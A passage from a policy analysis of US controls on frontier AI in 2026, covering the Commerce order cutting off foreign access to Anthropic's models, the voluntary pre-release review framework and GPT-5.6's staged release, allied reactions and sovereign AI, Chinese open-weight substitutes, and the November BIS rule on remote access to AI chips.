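But the government sent OpenAI a request before its general release, while it sent Anthropic an order with threats of prosecution after its model was already on sale. Sacks's account would explain the difference, because he says Anthropic had refused a request. The bad relationship may still have made officials less patient with the refusal. Anthropic was the only company known to have received such a letter, but it is much less certain that hostility was the main reason.

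### Which relation fits

The order required Anthropic to stop serving foreign users. Access ended within hours of Lutnick's letter and returned the day after the controls ended. Anthropic publicly opposed the order and, if Sacks is right, had earlier refused officials' request to withdraw the model. The letter did not bind OpenAI, which kept selling its own models to foreigners.

The main doubt is whether the order was lawful. If a court had decided that API access is not an export, Anthropic would have stopped only because it feared liability, which is closer to anticipating a control than to obeying one. But Lutnick had named the models and the users, threatened prosecution and reportedly told Amodei on a call what he expected. This left Anthropic much less room for judgement than OpenAI had in 2024, when it faced only a vague prospect of regulation. While the order was in force, Anthropic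 had no safe way to keep serving foreigners without a licence.

Americans at home lost access because of the order and because Anthropic could not check nationality. No control forbade serving them, but they would have kept their access if Lutnick had not sent the letter. It would be misleading to count their loss as Anthropic's free choice, or to cite it as proof that export law can take a model away from Americans.

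Some foreign users gained nothing when the order ended. In June, Anthropic needed a licence to serve a company in Shanghai, but its own terms already excluded the company before the letter and still did in July.

The order may also lead providers to hold back models when no law requires it. Anthropic warned investors that similar government actions could recur, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the review process that President Trump set up in June. That process is officially voluntary, so a company that delays a release because of Kessler's warning would be anticipating a control.

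## Government review of new models since June 2026 and the response abroad

Ten days before the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Companies could decline, but after the letter they had reason to wonder what would happen if they did. Within two weeks of the letter, OpenAI held back a new model because officials asked it to. Governments and businesses abroad began to ask how far they could rely on American AI.

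### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether an unreleased model is covered, give the government access to it and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

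Under the order's wording, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, though press accounts tend to describe this as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so ordinary customers could wait longer than a month.

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. David Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He understood the order to cover only models with a large jump in hacking ability, such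 as Anthropic's Mythos, not routine updates.

The order contains no rule about foreign customers, and it rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Trump may have had little choice about the licence. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) had argued in May that the administration lacked the authority to make vetting compulsory. An essay in Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no statute behind it.

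### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but gave them only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said officials had requested the limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models broadly, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

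Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. OpenAI said only that it had shared the names with them, while *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk analysis firm RANE, describes the partners as entities that the federal government had vetted. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading developers have accepted government approval rights over customers for their most advanced systems, which supports RANE's account.

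GPT-5.6 also does not fit well with Sacks's description of the order, because its version number suggests a routine update. The model may still have crossed the threshold, since version numbers are a poor guide to hacking ability, but the threshold is classified, so nobody outside the process can check.

### Why critics call it licensing

In *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, a Fortune column published four days after the Anthropic letter, Kahn (2026) argued that the United States now had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the system as involuntary preapproval in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the Center for American Progress, on the left, reached much the same conclusion.

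Adam Conner argues in his Center for American Progress article that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step created one. He reasons that the government now sets the standard a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public may have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

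Companies may face commercial pressure in addition to the threat. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) argues that none of the three largest American AI companies could realistically ignore the review, partly because business customers might refuse to buy a model that had not cleared it.

"Licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for permission and got it. In some ways, the arrangement protects a company less than a licence requirement would. An exporter who applies to BIS can look up the rule that requires the licence and appeal a denial, and BIS must decide by a legal deadline. A developer in the review has one advantage, the legal right to refuse, but it has no published standard to consult and, according to the Internet Governance Project, no appeal.

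### What the government withholds

The administration finished the framework by the beginning of August but has not published it, and most of what is known about its terms comes from leaks. According to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), which cites three sources who spoke to Axios, officials test models in secure environments, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of a model during the 30 days. That limit would hamper AI companies, which use their newest models in their own work.

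The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whoever makes them. Lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. The review therefore slows American companies that keep their weights private but does not affect Chinese models that anyone can download.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government first released 132 pages that revealed very little. In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies in a related security clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement.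 On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totaled 60 pages.

The government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the list includes a seven-page document from 31 July entitled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by another statute, and internal deliberations. The deliberations exemption normally protects drafts and advice, so a court may reject its use here if the seven pages are the policy that officials now apply.

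The White House says parts of the evaluation need to stay secret because national security tests can contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. This is a good reason to withhold the tests, since a hostile government could learn from them what American agencies fear most, but a much weaker reason to withhold the legal authority for the review.

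Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that the administration had also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI published an assessment with Britain's AI Security Institute in July, but it covered Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

In *The Many Open Questions*, written for Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) also asks whether the framework bars companies from sharing their models with other governments. The answer matters especially to allies such as Britain, whose own institute tests frontier models. If American companies could not show the institute a model until Washington had finished, British officials would have less time to prepare for what it could do.

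### Which customers had to wait

The delays of June and July affected customers outside the United States in different ways.

| Model | First offered | Customers outside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June, to the public | Lost it on 12 June, as Americans did, and could use it again from 1 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June, to a few security partners | Excluded when access resumed for a list of US organisations on 26 June, except as those organisations' employees |
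| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, to a small group of partners | Waited at least until 8 July, when the government reportedly cleared a broad release |

Most Americans also had to wait at least 12 days for GPT-5.6. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that the first recipients all appeared to be US companies. If so, every foreign customer had to wait while a few American competitors could start using it immediately.

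Mythos 5 is the clearest case of customers abroad being left out, though Anthropic had never sold it to the public.

The causes of later delays are harder to trace. In September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive". But according to CBS News, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. If a model comes out late, customers abroad can't tell whether officials asked for more time or the company needed it for its own testing.

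### The reaction in Europe

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. He was hosting the leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies in Evian within days of the Anthropic letter. Fortune (2026) described Macron as trying to use the rivalry between the United States and China to Europe's advantage, after a call with Beijing that one analyst called "unprecedented".

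*Dependence Day?*, a paper on the website of France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, treats the Anthropic order as a continuation of the American effort to contain Chinese technology, which had previously relied mainly on chip controls. But Anthropic's terms already excluded China, so most of the customers who lost access were in countries Washington does not regard as rivals. For Macron's purposes, the motive hardly matters, because an order that shuts down a service in France is equally disruptive whether it is aimed at China or at France.

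Woodward and Rogoyski urge governments that depend on American models to negotiate for standing guarantees, as they do for energy and defence supplies. They want published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for customers. They also advise users to keep at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, and a downloaded open-weight model as a fallback.

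The US government has shown little willingness to grant exemptions, and it refused Britain's request in June. It has offered conditional access in other cases. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted US export terms and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a large data-centre campus. An ally that asks for guaranteed access to models might face similar conditions.

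The next cut-off could also be easier to carry out. HSF Kramer's lawyers note on Mondaq that Anthropic changed its privacy policy after the letter so that it could collect data on citizenship and nationality. In June, Americans lost Fable 5 too, which gave the government a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic could separate its users by nationality, the government could cut off foreigners without annoying American voters and businesses. Allies would then have fewer people in Washington arguing on their behalf.

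### Sovereign AI programmes

Some governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI through sovereign AI: computing power, models or expertise under national control. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI and produced all 50 of the top-ranked general-purpose models, according to figures that Woodward and Rogoyski cite from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

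| Programme | Scale | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024; plans for a 5-gigawatt campus | American chips and export conditions |
| Saudi Arabia (HUMAIN) | More than $100 billion planned; target of 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology and the rules attached to it |
| European Union (InvestAI) | Target of €200 billion; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
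| United Kingdom | £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030 | American frontier models |

These programmes all began before June 2026, so the Anthropic order cannot have caused them. It may make them easier to defend to taxpayers.

Sovereign AI projects are also less independent than they look. About 70% of those in the think tank's index have at least one foreign partner, and four fifths of those partners are American. A country that builds a national data centre to avoid relying on American cloud companies still depends on BIS if it uses American chips, because BIS controls their export.

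Britain's public computing power for AI grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS, a measure of calculating speed, in the year after January 2025. But its best-known AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that training frontier models is unrealistic for almost every country.

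They find cheaper goals more promising. For tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run open-weight or licensed models on its own servers for sensitive work. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million dollars. These measures would let a tax office or a power grid operator keep working through another disruption like the one in June 2026, though with a less capable model.

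### The Galileo comparison

Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The possibility of denial was enough to make both rivals and long-standing allies build their own systems. Russia revived GLONASS, China built BeiDou and the European Union paid for Galileo, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars.

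Macron's complaint would have made sense to the Europeans who argued for Galileo, and the case for worrying is stronger now because the United States has actually withdrawn a model from its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski add that promises of access are even less credible for AI, because the private companies that provide it have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

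The comparison with Galileo fails on cost. Galileo had a fixed job, and a satellite that gives an accurate position today will still be useful in several years. Frontier models keep improving, and the cost of a leading model's final training run has grown by about 3.5 times a year since 2020, or roughly twelvefold every two years. A European model that matched the best American one on the day of its release would soon need a far more expensive successor, and Europe would have to keep increasing its spending for as long as it wanted to stay at the frontier.

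Europe's sovereign AI programmes also import their most important component, the chips. Galileo gave Europe its own navigation satellites and signal, but a European AI data centre full of American chips leaves the US government with a different way to apply pressure.

The other difference favours Europe. Unlike with GPS, anyone with enough hardware can download a capable model and keep it. A government that wants protection against a cut-off therefore does not have to build everything itself, but most of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

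### Chinese open-weight models as a substitute

The day after the Anthropic order, Zhipu released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model based on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese AI company, promised that its Fugu Ultra model offered frontier ability "without the risk of export controls". Lawfare saw all three announcements as responses to American policy.

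The advertising was certainly a response to US policy, but the models themselves can't have been, because a model the size of GLM-5.2, with 744 billion parameters, takes too long to train. Zhipu already had a product ready, and US policy gave it a selling point.

Open weights protect a customer from a sudden cut-off only if the customer has a copy. Customers who use the model through a cloud service can still lose access, and running it themselves takes a lot of hardware. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, the open model it released in July.

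Future access to Chinese open models is less certain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a warning from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing their best models, for example if someone used one to attack Chinese interests. The US government might also restrict Chinese open models. After reports in July that it was considering this, an association representing 179 start-up founders and companies wrote to the administration in defence of open weights. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others issued a joint statement that also defended them. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

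The substitutes are also weaker where the June order mattered most. British and American testers assessed Kimi K3's ability to exploit 41 recent software flaws. K3 never took control of the program, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on about 20. K3 scored 32% overall, compared with 24% for the previous best open model. These results give reason to doubt one security firm's finding that GLM-5.2 had equalled Mythos, which the Wall Street Journal reported and Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) mentioned three weeks before the assessment.

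The gap was smaller in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so paying customers would not have got the same performance from them. The difference between K3 and an American model would probably matter much less for translation, customer service or ordinary programming.

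### Whether restrictions send customers to China

The controls may push customers towards Chinese AI, as critics often say, but Chinese open models were already popular before the order. *Outside the U.S. and Europe, the momentum of China's open source AI* (Kahn, 2025) described their progress in November 2025, seven months before the order. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argued in March, also before the order, that governments should prefer open weights because no vendor can withdraw them.

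Price was another reason to switch. Gordon (2026) reported in June that a million tokens of output cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5, about 14 times as much. A company that moved to DeepSeek that month might have done so for price, security of supply or both.

The start-up association's July letter contains one of the few adoption figures. In a survey of founders backed by the American start-up investor Y Combinator, nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their production work on open-weight models. That share is high but not conclusive. The association was campaigning for open weights, the survey did not separate Chinese models from others, and the companies mostly used American hosting services or their own hardware. There is also no earlier figure for comparison.

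A better test would compare the share of work going to Chinese models before and after 12 June in countries that lost access. It would still need to allow for Kimi K3, whose release in July would have attracted customers anyway.

The effect may also have been small because the order lasted 18 days and covered two models. A customer in Warsaw who lost Fable 5 could use another Anthropic model, or buy from OpenAI or Google, much more easily than they could move to a Chinese model and find the hardware to run it. The order probably changed long-term plans more than it changed what people used that month. Fortune reported in July that more businesses, including American ones, were talking about open models.

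On this evidence, customers had already begun moving to Chinese models because of price and quality, and American restrictions may have added to that shift. A long or repeated cut-off would have a more lasting effect, because customers who have paid to switch have less reason to come back.

### The case for early review

Defenders of the controls can cite the models' capabilities. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that had manipulated the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. The model did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic later reported that a preview of Mythos had found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*, officials suspected that Chinese users would use American models to attack American infrastructure.

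Reviewing a model before release is also less disruptive than withdrawing it afterwards, because customers have not yet built anything on it. The businesses that lost access to Fable 5 had to stop in the middle of their work. Customers abroad also benefit if the review catches a problem early.

One objection is that a delay hurts defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere. In Commey's starting example, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. The chance of having found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e^(−rate × *t*).

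After a year under restriction, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute, so the restriction would still be holding back a larger share of defenders than of attackers. After 30 days, only about 8% of attackers and 6% of defenders would have one. A delay as short as the order's review period therefore holds back nearly everyone in both groups, and its value depends on how the government and its partners use the time.

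Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they fix their systems before attackers find a substitute for the model and before its public release. If defenders need 30 days on average, then on Commey's assumptions each would have about a one-in-three chance of finishing within the 12 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its clearance. A 30-day preview would raise that chance to about 61%. These rates are illustrative, but they suggest that a very short preview may annoy customers without protecting many systems.

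Commey doesn't conclude that companies should release everything immediately. Opportunistic criminals usually have no substitute, so an open release would give them a new capability, and nobody can recall weights once they are public.

Some supporters of review want it to be compulsory. An essay in Just Security argues that a voluntary system can't bind unwilling developers. Rozenshtein notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. Amodei also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

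Conner also accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model. He wants Congress to grant that power for limited periods, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The disagreement is therefore more about whether governments should examine dangerous models under a published law than about whether they should examine them at all. A law would also help allies, because they could read the criteria before building on a model.

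### A voluntary delay under threat

No law required OpenAI to delay the general release of GPT-5.6 beyond 26 June. The executive order creates no licence requirement, and nothing suggests that BIS had imposed one by letter.

OpenAI more likely gave up its planned launch because it expected the government to impose a control. At the time, Anthropic's two best models were unavailable because, according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a similar request. Altman complained about the change of plan, so a shared worry is unlikely to have been the main cause, although OpenAI may have come to agree with the government about the value of testing by September.

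OpenAI's decision to restrict access in anticipation of a government limit was much closer to compliance with a legal requirement than its 2024 block on China. Officials named the model, asked for a limit and had shown two weeks earlier how quickly they could impose one. OpenAI also broadened access only after the government agreed, as a licence would have required.

If OpenAI had refused, the government would have had to act on a disputed reading of export law and perhaps defend it in court. Because OpenAI agreed, nobody tested that reading. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 also had no order to challenge, whereas Legion LegalTech could sue over the Anthropic letter.

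Most Americans also had to wait, so the delay was only partly a restriction on foreigners. Foreign customers were worse off than Americans only if the government or OpenAI left them off the list of early partners because of their location. The Foundation for American Innovation's description suggests that this happened, but the government has refused to release the records that identify its trusted partners.

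## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

The June order controlled access to models. In November 2026 BIS returned to controlling chips, this time those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. US rules had kept these companies from buying the most powerful chips, but a Chinese laboratory could still rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Anyone who sends covered chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. A company counts as coming from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS also began requiring licences for chips going to five more countries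 and repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule could affect AI providers that serve Chinese-owned customers from foreign data centres. Microsoft, for example, sells OpenAI's models to companies in China through servers in places such as Singapore.

### How renting got around the chip controls

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed an earlier gap that had let Chinese companies buy chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the rule required sellers to get a licence to supply the chips, anywhere in the world, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau.

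BIS did not say whether this also covered companies that only rented the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), demand moved to China's neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips. Data centres there sold computing time to Chinese companies, and some of the chips probably went on to China illegally. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access the "path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips.

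BIS's May 2025 warning discouraged part of this trade without banning it. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS treated the training of AI models for Chinese firms as a red flag and could add a foreign cloud company to the Entity List if its training work could support weapons or military intelligence. Renting chips to a Chinese company for ordinary commercial work still appeared legal.

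### What 12 million TPP amounts to

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations it can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre could give Chinese companies remote access to up to 757 H100s without a licence.

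The limit is equivalent to 95 servers with eight chips each. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach it. National Law Review puts it at 334 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence.

A laboratory just within the limit could do at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Training runs don't reach a chip's peak speed. If the laboratory managed 40% of peak, or 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, it would need about 13 months to train a model that took 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the Treasury bans investment in a Chinese developer. A model that took a tenth as many operations would need 39 days. The limit therefore leaves room for research and small models but makes training a large one very slow.

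The count covers all of a data centre's customers from D:5 countries and Macau together. It also combines "linked data centres", separate sites that share work over a network as if they were one. An operator can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips between Malaysia and Thailand if the two sites share work in this way. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

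| Arrangement, with no other customers from D:5 countries or Macau | TPP | Licence under the 12 million TPP test? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese start-up rents 500 H100s in Norway | 7.9 million | No |
| Two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, at linked sites in Malaysia and Thailand | 12.7 million | Yes |
| Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Norway | 15.8 million | Yes |
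| Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s in Norway, only to recommend products | 15.8 million | No, if the supplier reports it to BIS |
| Chinese company rents 1,000 H100s in Virginia | 15.8 million | No, because the chips never left the United States |

### Checking customers and changing uses

A chip seller has to find out which companies rent computing power from the data centres it supplies. BIS expects it to collect the results of each data centre's checks on those companies, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about a forbidden use. Sellers therefore have a reason to avoid data centres that keep poor records, even if those data centres are honest.

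The rule also applies to chips after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 H100s to a Japanese game studio. The studio leaves, and the operator wants to rent them to Lanhe, the invented electronics company in Hangzhou. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence, even if another company imported the chips. WilmerHale points out that the rule has no exception for data centres run by American companies. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), sellers must warn buyers about this in advance.

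Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main threat is that they won't be able to buy more American chips. The deadline is tight because BIS may take 90 days to decide an application. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that has applied but not received a licence by the deadline. BIS will review applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, but has not published the factors it will weigh.

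The exception for commercial recommender systems lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep renting chips to choose which products or videos users see. The company must use the computing power only for this purpose, and the supplier must file a report with BIS. BIS reasons that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content. ByteDance could rent chips abroad to decide which TikTok video comes next, but above the limit, the data centre renting them out would need a licence to let ByteDance run a chatbot on them.

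### Whether API sales from foreign data centres count

BIS wrote the rule in terms of computing power, and it is unclear how far it covers a provider that sells answers from a model. In *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), Jones Day interprets the rule as requiring a licence when companies use remote access to train or supply models for D:5 entities.

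BIS's explanation supports that reading. The control covers computing power that a data centre provides "to or for" a Chinese company. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that "for" includes access by a customer from elsewhere who trains models for a D:5 company or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company". SI (super intelligence) is the government's term for AI here.

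Suppose Calloway, the invented American provider, rents servers in Ireland and uses them to answer API requests from Lanhe. The data centre's customer is then American. Whether Calloway is "providing" a model to Lanhe depends on whether the word means handing over a copy of the weights or letting Lanhe use the model, which is how most AI companies provide one. Under the first meaning, Calloway's API sales are outside the rule.

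The narrow meaning fits BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, which distinguished between using software and receiving it. BIS also says the data-centre control is meant to stop companies from countries of concern from training advanced models, and an API customer isn't training a model unless it uses the answers for distillation. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS said it was putting no new restrictions on API access, and one might expect it to say so clearly if its position had changed.

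The broad meaning fits the rest of BIS's explanation better. BIS writes about preventing the "training or running" of advanced models, and a provider that answers API requests is running one. The recommender exception also suggests that BIS meant to cover everyday use, since a company that only recommends products would hardly need an exception from a rule that covered only training. These passages mainly concern Chinese companies that run their own models on rented chips, so they don't settle Calloway's case. But a cautious lawyer would probably tell Calloway to assume that large API sales from Ireland are covered.

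Most individual API customers would stay far below the limit. At an assumed price of $2.50 an hour per chip, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $17 million. A factory in Shenzhen that summarises its maintenance records would use a tiny fraction of that. ByteDance would far exceed the limit if a tenth of its billion-dollar yearly spending with Microsoft paid for chips abroad.

Small customers could still matter because their use is added together. Calloway would have to estimate how much of its Irish computing power its Chinese-owned customers used in total, even though each chip may serve hundreds of companies in an hour and Calloway bills by the token. BIS measures the limit in chips, which suits a company that rents out whole servers much better than one that sells model output.

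Anthropic can more easily answer a data centre's questions about customers because it bans Chinese-owned companies. OpenAI and Google still sell to such companies in Singapore, so they may have to track how much computing power those customers use and where.

A provider can also keep such customers simply by serving them from the United States. The rule applies to exported chips, and National Law Review concludes that it doesn't cover computing power rented from data centres there. If Calloway answered Lanhe's requests from Virginia, it would need no licence under this rule for a service that might require one if provided from Ireland. Lanhe would wait slightly longer for each answer, and the move would be a larger problem for customers that want their data to stay in their own region.

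### Five countries and an exclusion for American companies

BIS now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for, because it sees an unacceptable risk that chips sent there will end up with forbidden users. About 40 countries already faced this kind of licence requirement, according to Legal 500. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains.

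Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States don't need this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The table shows how the two controls would treat different companies that want to put several thousand chips in Malaysia.

| Buyer | Licence because the chips are going to Malaysia? | Licence if the site gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|
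| American cloud company | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian subsidiary of an American company | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
| Malaysian telecoms company | Yes | Yes |
| German cloud company | Yes | Yes |

The exclusion favours American companies. An American provider can open a data centre in Malaysia without permission from BIS, while a local competitor has to apply for it and might be refused. Oracle's plans for Malaysia would probably have broken the Diffusion Rule's limits, but it now faces no such limit there. Governments that want national computing power to protect themselves against another order like the one in June will find it quicker to rent from an American company, but that would maintain the dependence they hoped to reduce.

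BIS has a reasonable argument for treating American companies differently, since it can inspect and punish them more easily than a small operator abroad. Smugglers also tend to work through new or obscure companies. But the distinction is crude, because a German cloud company with an excellent record needs a licence while a careless American one doesn't.

The United Arab Emirates got better terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS presumes it will approve applications, and approved companies need no licence. Commerce says it will consider import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion of the new rule.

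### What the repeal of the Diffusion Rule changes

Commerce had not enforced the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal changes little in practice. For a model provider such as Calloway, the main gain is that BIS can no longer simply start enforcing the control on model weights. BIS can still use an is-informed letter to stop a particular transfer, as it did in June. But since the repeal, providers have had no published rule that specifies in advance which models are too powerful to send abroad.

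### The dispute over BIS's authority

ECRA lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. BIS argues that it is still controlling items, namely the chips, and that renting them to a Chinese company is a forbidden use. This is a serious argument because export law has long let BIS restrict what buyers do with American goods.

The argument is strongest at the moment of sale. A company that ships H100s to Malaysia knowing that a Chinese laboratory will rent them is exporting a controlled item for a particular purpose. The argument is weaker for chips that have been in Malaysia for years. BIS can at least point to a change of use if an operator changes customers, but if the operator keeps serving the same Chinese customer, there is no new export and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

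BIS's earlier positions also count against it. It had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, and it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House has passed that bill but the Senate has not, although its sponsors there include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless the Senate passes it first.

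The bill would settle the argument and also extend to chips in the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Latham & Watkins note that it covers remote access to any item under BIS's rules. It might also let BIS control API access to a model if BIS classed the model itself as a controlled item, which was the disputed step in the Anthropic order.

In its press release for the rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is unusual, and WilmerHale takes it as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. A court would judge the rule on its legal basis, whoever wrote it, but a challenger would certainly quote BIS's earlier advice.

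BIS's claim about past rentals is even more contentious. It now maintains that the 2023 headquarters rule always covered some of them, because chips are "for" a Chinese company if that company is the only or main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of its computing power. Suppose a site in Johor has had 600 H100s since 2024 and rents 400 of them to a Chinese laboratory. The laboratory's share is 6.3 million TPP, which is well under the new limit but two thirds of the site's computing power. On BIS's reading, whoever supplied the chips for that purpose without a licence broke the law, and BIS advises companies in violation to report themselves.

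Morrison Foerster call these claims significant but contestable. The May 2025 warning is good evidence against them. If renting most of a data centre to a Chinese company had been illegal since 2023, BIS would have had little reason to treat training for Chinese firms as merely a warning sign of other offences.

### The effect on Chinese laboratories

Moonshot AI expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to foreign data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule would not necessarily cut off all access, because it allows rentals below the limit, BIS may grant licences above it, and it does not cover data centres in the United States. Moonshot has an interest in how people see its prospects, though a company looking for investors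 would be more likely to play down such a delay than to exaggerate it.

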